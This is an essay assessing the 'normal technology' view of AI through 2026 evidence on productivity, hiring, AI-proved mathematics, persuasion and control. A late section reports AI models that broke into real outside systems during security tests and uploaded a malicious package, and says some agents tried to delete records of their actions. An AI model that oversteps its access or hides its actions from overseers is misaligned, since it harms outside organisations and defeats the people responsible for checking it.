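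Acemoglu thought the 0.66% estimate for productivity growth might be too high because the experiments used tasks with a clear standard of success. He expected smaller savings on tasks where the right decision depends on the circumstances and the result is hard to score. He expected total output to grow by more than productivity, by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

A more basic objection is that the formula counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, and leaves out new products, faster research and better ways to organise a business. Acemoglu's method, applied to the electrified factory, would have counted the energy saved, which was less than 1% of costs, but not the much larger gains from rearranging the machines. But those gains took decades to spread, so the objection is a reason to expect a larger effect eventually, not within the ten years Acemoglu considers.

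### Programmers with and without AI

Acemoglu's cost savings came from short tasks that researchers had designed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested AI on real work. In a study for METR, they paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The programmers had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the typical project had more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 jobs that needed doing, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

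The jobs took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings helped explain the result. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best, where they had the least to learn from it.

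People who doubted AI's economic value often quoted the 19% figure, but it came from only 16 people, and the margin of error ran from 2 to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned that beginners, or programmers starting a new project, might well work faster with AI. Their finding that experienced programmers can misjudge their own speed by about 40 percentage points matters more in the long run, because it leaves little reason to trust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

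METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers had taken 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both margins of error include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Between 30 and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

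Leaving out tasks where AI helps can hide the time it saves. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 25% of the total time, but if the programmer submits only the five tasks where it doesn't help, the trial will find no saving. By early 2026 the 19% slowdown was out of date, but because of this distortion METR had no trustworthy number to replace it.

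METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April. The median worker reported doing work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable with AI, depending on how the question was worded, and working three times as fast. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people gave at least two answers that put the gain at tenfold or more. METR could inspect the work of two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated.

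A November pilot avoided these problems by asking everyone to make the same AI training program run faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so the pilot can't show how much faster either was than a person working alone. The task was also one that a computer could score. Still, the pilot is evidence that better models continue to help skilled workers, as METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic also implies.

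### Why faster coding has not replaced programmers

Narayanan thinks AI has not greatly reduced companies' need for programmers because it speeds up only the coding, which he thinks was about a third of the work. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published from a talk he gave at a machine-learning conference in Seoul that July, he divides the job into three parts: deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result. Delivery includes testing the software, fitting it into a customer's systems and understanding it well enough to answer for it.

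Computer scientists have a formula for such cases, known as Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding takes up one third of a programmer's time and becomes 10 times as fast, the programmer works 1.43 times as fast overall (1 / 0.7). Even if coding took no time, the programmer would be only 1.5 times as fast.

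Narayanan expects companies to use that gain to build more software, though they could instead build the same software with 30% fewer programmers. He says each earlier wave of programming tools made programmers nearly ten times as productive, yet the number of programmers grew roughly ten-thousandfold. He also points out that the number of translators has stayed fairly stable, although machine translation came close to human quality almost a decade ago. His example of bank tellers is less reassuring. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers, but the number of tellers fell later as customers moved to online banking.

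Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, provide better evidence that coding isn't the only obstacle. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but output and employment changed less than coding productivity did. With AI agents, work was delayed at code review, where a colleague checks each change before the company accepts it. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

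CircleCI, which runs automated tests on its customers' software, found a similar pattern in 28 million test runs, according to O'Reilly. Activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main version of the code fell by 7%. These figures suggest that teams were starting much more work than they finished, though they can't establish that AI was the cause.

The weak point in Narayanan's explanation is the assumption that AI will affect only a third of the job. Agents can also write tests, review code and draft a specification. If they made 80% of the job ten times as fast, the whole job would be about 3.6 times as fast, according to the formula. Whether companies give agents those tasks depends largely on how much they can trust the results.

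### Capability and reliability

Narayanan's group at Princeton tried to measure that trust separately from ability. Suppose an agent scores 70% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. It may solve the same 70 tasks every time, in which case a company can safely give it those. Or it may have a 70% chance of solving any task on any attempt. It would then solve a given task three times in a row only 34% of the time (0.7³), and the company would have to check all its work. The agent benchmarks the group examined give both agents the same score.

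The group therefore used ten to twelve measures of reliability. Besides consistency, these covered how well an agent copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell if it has succeeded, and whether people can undo the damage when it fails. Misspelling a name, for example, does less harm than deleting a company's customer database. The researchers used two benchmarks to test models that three leading AI companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply over that period, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

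Narayanan concludes that, for now, companies can have an agent that does any two of three things: handles many kinds of task, works without supervision and does work where mistakes are serious. For example, a company can let a general agent summarise its meetings unsupervised, but should not let it pay suppliers that way. This supports the diffusion argument, because supervision takes time and people have to learn how to do it. It also gives some support to the capability argument, because people are often more dependable than equally accurate agents.

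The value of a five-point gain, however, depends on where the agent started. An agent that improves from 90 to 95% fails half as often, while one that improves from 60 to 65% still fails about a third of the time. Two benchmarks also cover only a small part of the work that companies might hand over, and the talk predates OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. Users can sometimes make up for an unreliable model, as Meyerson and colleagues did in the Tower of Hanoi by having copies of a model vote on answers. But voting helps only when the copies make different mistakes and their answers are easy to compare.

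### Programs rewritten in days

Some software work has changed much faster than the history of electricity would suggest. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub used agents to rebuild the system behind its own coding agent in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer who did most of the work, with a team in support, estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two.

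These projects fit Narayanan's explanation in one respect. When programmers rewrite a program, the old version settles most questions about what the new one should do, and they can run the two side by side to find mistakes. Most of the remaining work is coding, the part that AI speeds up.

But the rewrites also weaken one reason for expecting slow change, which is that old software never wears out. That matters less if a company can replace a large program in weeks. Replacing a bank's forty-year-old payment system would be a harder test, because the people who knew why it works as it does may have retired.

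Researchers at Epoch AI asked AI judges to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to do the work that 41 people contributed to OpenAI's public Codex project. The judges estimated that in the spring of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler. The contributors also work for or alongside OpenAI, so they are probably among the most skilled users of Codex.

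### Pay and hours in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied whether time saved with AI affects workers' pay or hours. They surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. The latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark could match each person's answers to official records of pay and hours, so the study did not rely on workers to remember these figures.

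Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay changed for chatbot users with how it changed for similar people who did not use chatbots. If both groups' pay rises by 4%, the estimated effect is zero, even if the users earned more from the start. They found effects very close to zero, even for daily users, and could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2% by December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. An earlier version had ruled out effects above 1% (FlowingData, 2025).

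Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, 93% of workers had tried one on the job and 28% used one daily. But only 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Of the users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking what the AI had written. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this period to the low part of the J-curve, when firms are reorganising and have gained little from it. They also found that some users had moved into better-paid occupations and that their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect the average.

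This is some of the strongest evidence for the diffusion argument because it combines a large sample with official records. But it covers pay and hours, not output, so employers could have gained from AI without sharing the benefit with workers. Comparing users with non-users also misses changes that affect both groups, such as a fall in what clients will pay for a press release. The records stop in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use.

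### Young workers

The most important evidence of faster change comes from American payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

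The gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no such gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of the research, suggests that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, while experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down.

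Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and part of it appeared before ChatGPT. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do those tasks.

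Humlum and Vestergaard provide the best reason for doubt. They found that young people's employment fell similarly in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for the fall. AI could still have contributed to it. A firm may hire fewer trainees because it expects AI to do their work soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that already uses AI. The Danish records also end before the American gap widened from 15 to 19%.

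Studies from two other countries in autumn 2026 reached different results. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in other occupations, although total employment in France showed no clear decline. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had greatly reduced hiring, and that young Canadians were also having more trouble getting hired in jobs that AI hardly affects. A general slump in youth hiring could explain the Canadian figures, but it could not explain a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs like the one in the United States.

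If AI caused even half of the American gap, it changed the prospects of one group of workers within four years. The economy as a whole could still change slowly, because an employer can stop hiring trainees right away but needs years to rebuild a business around AI.

### Counting users and measuring output

AI is spreading fast when measured by the number of users. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and the share that used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. By that measure, use rose from 17.3% of businesses in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is slightly more than businesses had predicted in the Census Bureau's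 *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), where between 20 and 23% expected to be using AI within six months.

The figure depends heavily on what the survey counts. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, 18% of firms used AI, but the share was 32% when Census economists weighted each firm by its number of employees in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), because large firms use AI more than small ones. Employees also use AI without their employer's knowledge. About 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. That number appears to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, and they are probably keener on technology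 than most firms.

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found that since 19 October the Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence", because a presidential order requires the term. About 41% of firms with 250 or more employees had said yes to the earlier wording. Some of the next change in the figures may come from the new term rather than from a change in use, because some people would not call software such as a spelling checker "Super Intelligence".

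In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) considers the adoption of generative AI "boring even". In his account, people hear about a tool, watch early users, try it and keep it if it helps, as they did with earlier inventions. This doesn't settle how fast people adopt AI. American factories took ten years, from 1899 to 1909, to raise the electric share of their power from 5 to 25%. Businesses appear to be adopting AI faster, but the comparison is unfair because the factory figure measures how much of the work electricity did, while a business counts as an AI user even if only one employee asked a chatbot one question in the past two weeks.

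Researchers who look for economic effects of AI find very little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but that executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. When the Census Bureau asked about jobs last winter, 2.3% of American firms said AI had led them to employ more people and 2.0% said fewer. Only about 18% of firms were using AI, so if the answers came from those firms, nearly a quarter of them had changed their staffing, with almost as many reducing it as increasing it.

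A simple calculation shows how the two pictures can both be true. The gain in output is roughly the share of workers who use AI, times the share of their working hours they spend using it, times the percentage increase in their output during those hours. The table assumes a 40-hour week and a 25% gain in output per hour of use. The 25% figure is implied by Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

| Workers who use AI | Hours of use a week | Gain in total output |
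|---|---|---|
| 41% | 1.5 | 0.4% |
| 82% | 1.5 | 0.8% |
| 41% | 15 | 3.8% |

Doubling the number of users would only raise the gain from 0.4% to 0.8%. If the same people used AI ten times as much, the gain would be nearly 4%, but a survey that counts users would show no change. So AI can reach most workers within a few years and still add little to the economy, as the diffusion argument holds. Its effect could also grow quickly after the number of users has levelled off.

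National productivity statistics can't yet settle the question. A gain of 0.4% over three years is little more than 0.1% a year, and productivity growth often changes by much more than that from one year to the next. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years and reduce employment by 0.7%. Their productivity forecast is about seven times Acemoglu's annual rate but still less than half a percentage point a year, so if they are right, the gain will probably appear in individual firms' records before it shows in the national figures.

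## The AI advances of 2026 and how the sceptics answered

In July 2026 Narayanan told a conference of machine-learning researchers that AI had a very long way to go before it thought like people. By the end of November AI had settled two of the most famous problems in mathematics. Over the same months several AI companies admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and METR estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. The mathematical results matter for the argument about capability, the break-ins for the argument about control, and METR's estimate mostly for the argument about diffusion.

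### Three results in mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite. In September OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. Shepherd (2026) summarises the company's account in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*. Different groups of AI agents tried different versions of the problem, and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, combined what they learned. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached a proposed solution after 88 hours, then spent another 17 hours writing and checking it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

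By that account, people set up the search and the agents did the mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, disputes it. He had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and asked whether their private Codex sessions had informed OpenAI's work. OpenAI denies having seen their work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

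OpenAI's next release was much broader. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and reported progress on 9% of them. It counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000.

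People contributed little to most of these results beyond choosing the problem. The model got a single prompt in most cases, according to an article that Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises. The most important result was an exception, since OpenAI said it had not come from the standard procedure. It concerned prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, amounts to the claim that

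size of the error in the estimate ≲ x^(1/2)

if one ignores factors that grow much more slowly than x. OpenAI's October paper proved a weaker version with x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. The October result allows the estimate to be wrong by about 10^21, or 5%, while the full hypothesis allows an error of only about 10^12, or one part in 18 billion.

Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, the same day as the Navier–Stokes result, after working on it with Claude for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the right harder setting. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

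He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers certified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks: that the formal statement matched the real hypothesis, that the code compiled, that the theorem it proved was exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted every step. Two of those programs have been proven unable to accept a false argument, as long as standard set theory is sound.

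### Marcus's answers

The day after the October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI had told the public almost nothing about how its system worked. OpenAI had not described the architecture or training, or said whether the model wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean. Marcus concluded that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean with no value outside mathematics, and that nobody could tell which.

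He also wrote that the failure rate was unknown. It can be partly inferred from the figure of 4,000 problems, which implies that the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten. He was mostly right about disclosure. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published its prompts and short summaries of the model's attempts for only ten proofs. But secrecy about the method is no reason to doubt the theorems, since anyone can run the Lean proofs to check them.

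Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the November proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it did not mean AGI had arrived, because Claude had needed an exceptionally talented mathematician to guide it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* agrees that this result seems to have needed its human guide, but adds that other recent AI results did not. Marcus's argument therefore applies to the Riemann proof but hardly at all to the October papers. It also sets a high bar for AGI, because no mathematician had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, alone or with colleagues.

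Marcus has a better argument about tools. Claude and Alpöge had Lean to check their work and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics written by hundreds or even thousands of people. Doctors have nothing similar. No program can tell a doctor within seconds whether a treatment plan is correct, so a model cannot learn medicine by proposing a million plans and keeping the ones that pass. Marcus predicted in 2024 that such methods would help more with mathematics than with other subjects, and so far they have.

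But other subjects have quick checks too. Programmers can test their code, and AI researchers can measure how fast a model trains. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same observation as Marcus but finds it alarming. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky writes that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which is not weapons-grade but might soon be.

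Marcus preferred a comparison with Deep Blue, whose chess victory in 1997 did not change the world. The comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general assistant that also writes most of Anthropic's code. Marcus added that he had heard of no new mathematical techniques in the proof, but he wrote this two days after Alpöge released it, before anyone had had time to read it.

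### Proofs that nobody understands

Other critics accept that the computer checks are sound but think that such checks miss the purpose of a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. Ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, but a reader can in principle follow one and see why the theorem is true without trusting anybody. A reader of 17 million lines of code has to trust the checking programs.

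Experts had trouble even with Alpöge's short description of the argument. One told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A second proof, written by a human, might have helped. On the day of the announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked separately from Alpöge, but readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

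This is a serious complaint about what mathematics gained, but it is a poor argument about capability, because a system can do something that its users cannot follow. AI proofs are also not always opaque. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had unpacked the October result on primes, and that one called its implications "staggering". Alpöge expects people to simplify his proof enormously. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks mathematicians will probably take years to reconstruct its ideas.

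Narayanan had anticipated some of this in July, when he said that human understanding is central to why people do science and that research would need new jobs for people who extract that understanding from AI's answers. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, has asked his colleagues to care less about who proves a theorem first and more about "proof digestion", as he calls it. If they do, AI will have changed what mathematicians work on, but they will still have plenty to do.

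### Creativity before and after July

Narayanan's strongest claim about capability that month, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, was that language models seemed nowhere close to making the great creative discoveries in which a scientist finds a surprising connection between fields that look unrelated. He allowed that there might be a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics.

His explanation, based partly on Chollet's work, was that people seem to build complicated ideas out of a few simple ones, because their limited memory forces them to find efficient ways of thinking about a problem. They also improve those ways of thinking as they go, which is why someone can sleep on a problem and solve it the next day. He said today's AI systems cannot do that. He called these ideas hypotheses that needed testing.

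At first, events seemed to support him. In August, Claude made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis but could not prove the hypothesis itself, according to Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Then, in October, OpenAI published a paper on primes that describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Frank Calegari called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis).

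Another October paper dealt with equations such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no computer program can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They could not prove the same for fractions, because the obvious route required a certain kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's proof avoids needing such a formula. In the November proof, Alpöge expected other mathematicians to "fall out of their chairs" at one of Claude's suggestions, which concerned how many times to repeat a key operation.

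The October paper on primes combined methods that people had invented, so some readers saw little originality in it. But Narayanan's own description of a great discovery is close to that, so "nowhere close" was out of date within three months, at least for mathematics. His explanation may still hold for work that no program can check. He and his colleagues were preparing to test this by giving AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers had studied but not yet published on, so that the agents could not find the answer online. Those researchers would then judge the agents' ideas.

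### Self-improvement and the economy

In the same talk, Narayanan explained why he was not worried about recursive self-improvement. He said people in AI treat four kinds of progress as one and assume that the first will bring the others almost automatically. He compared them to explorers who use a single name for all of Hawaii, which is fine from a distance but confusing once they are close enough to choose an island.

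| Kind of progress | What it means | Narayanan's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | An AI system builds its own successor | Achievable in a laboratory, and most useful for things like speed and efficiency |
| Humanlike AI | AI matches people across many mental abilities | A very long way off, with creativity one of many barriers |
| Economically transformative AI | AI can do a wide range of valuable tasks | Already here, but people need a couple of decades to use it fully |
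| Superintelligence | AI goes far beyond people | Limited by obstacles that no laboratory can remove |

As the third row shows, he thinks AGI has already arrived by one common definition, even though he is known as a critic of AI hype. In his view, the remaining obstacles lie in the slow later stages of adoption, and people would gradually deal with them even if models stopped improving. He sees no point in a national race to AGI because no laboratory milestone would produce the economic benefits.

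His examples for the fourth row are medicine and weather. A superintelligence might invent a cancer drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to test it, often on thousands of people over 10 to 15 years. And no intelligence could forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements keep growing. If an error doubles every d days, then after t days

error = starting error × 2^(t/d)

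If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, forecasting the weather a year ahead as accurately as tomorrow's would take measurements roughly 10^55 times as precise. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people are already close to the limit of how well they can be done.

The weather example is sound, but it is weak evidence about tasks that don't involve chaotic systems. The medical example shows that each drug will take years, but medicine as a whole could still improve quickly. Suppose doctors start trials of ten new drugs each year and one works. If AI chose the candidates well enough for five to work, patients would get five times as many new drugs, even if each trial took as long as before.

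The four kinds of progress are different, but they may still affect one another. A company that automated its research could put the extra effort into the abilities that AI lacks. Narayanan replies that the term "self-improvement" covers too much. He says it ranges from a model trying thousands of small changes to its own design and keeping the ones that help, which software has done for years, to AI replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world.

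The best measurement of where AI companies stand between those extremes is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. Using internal data from Anthropic, METR (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

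The estimate partly fits Narayanan's account, because he expected progress on well-specified tasks. It is also compatible with slow diffusion, because faster research does not shorten the time firms and regulators take to reorganise. But he had said that his framework held only until a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, and a doubling in research speed is the kind of change people would see at the start of one.

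They would also see it if the process were about to level off. Suppose that every unit of progress makes AI good enough to contribute another r units, which in turn lead to r² more, and so on. The total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. If r is 0.5, progress settles at twice the old speed and stays there. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and a doubling is only an early stage. One measurement cannot distinguish these cases. A second estimate a year later, with the speed-up still at two or already at four, would be much more informative.

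The new mathematics had almost no economic effect outside the laboratories. Marcus noted that Anthropic's share price hardly moved after the Riemann announcement, and he quoted a Google DeepMind employee who said that solving an old problem in pure mathematics does not immediately increase profit margins. But mathematicians adopted AI very quickly. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, and the true share was probably much higher.

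Mathematicians' institutions have been slower, as one would expect from the diffusion argument. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement that reserves credit for humans. Quanta Magazine observes that this makes perfect sense if AI is another tool, because nobody lists a calculator as a co-author. But OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic names Claude as the author. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, thinks no human should get credit for a proof that OpenAI's model found in May, even though the proof used a lot of mathematics that people had created.

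### Models that broke into real systems

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several such cases in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta's and Google's models did similar things, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

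People who accept the control argument can say that these were ordinary engineering failures. The models were doing the job their testers had set, and a properly isolated network would have stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar precaution, least privilege.

People who reject the argument can point to what happened after the mistake. Anthropic found that its models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned. It saw no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but some of OpenAI's agents had tried to delete the records of what they did at Hugging Face. If companies sometimes set up networks wrongly, how a model behaves when it gets out matters a great deal.

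Both readings are reasonable, and together they undermine a different part of the normal technology view, the expectation that businesses will be careful for commercial reasons. Four leading AI companies, with more expertise than almost any customer, failed to keep their models inside a test. Ignorance was not the problem, because the techniques for isolating a computer are decades old.

The Riemann proof offers a more encouraging example of control. The people who verified it did not have to trust Claude's goals. They exported the proof in an inert form, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere, and ran checkers written by different people. Aaronson warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit flaws in Lean to prove something false, though he saw no sign of that here, and two of the checkers were built to rule it out. Control worked here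 without alignment, but it depended on an exact definition of a correct proof, and nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmless action on the internet.

Narayanan would rather limit what people hand over to AI. He said in July that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be a disaster for dignity and democracy even if the AI were aligned. He also advised researchers to resist using agents as "black boxes" that take an instruction and return a finished result. OpenAI's October papers came from a process very close to that, and their success shows how strong the temptation to use agents this way will be.

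### Persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

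The study did not test whether AI could talk people into harming themselves. A donation costs the giver money, but most people who give to a charity are glad to have helped it. A direct test would have to persuade people to do something like give their savings to a swindler, and no ethics committee would approve that. So the study does not refute the prediction as worded. It does weaken the reasoning behind it, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected few tasks at which AI could far outperform skilled people, and people have practised persuasion for as long as they have had language.

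AI's advantage also seems to depend on the setting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot covertly argue against its users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. In an experiment with 3,160 people, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

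The forecasting prediction has held up better, although the evidence is older. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest between AI models and people. In October 2025 it reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, which would bring them level with superforecasters around the end of 2026. A tie would not refute the prediction, which is that AI will not gain a meaningful lead over people, and many of the contest's questions are about things like prices and temperatures rather than politics. But GPT-4.5 is now a very old model, so its score is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

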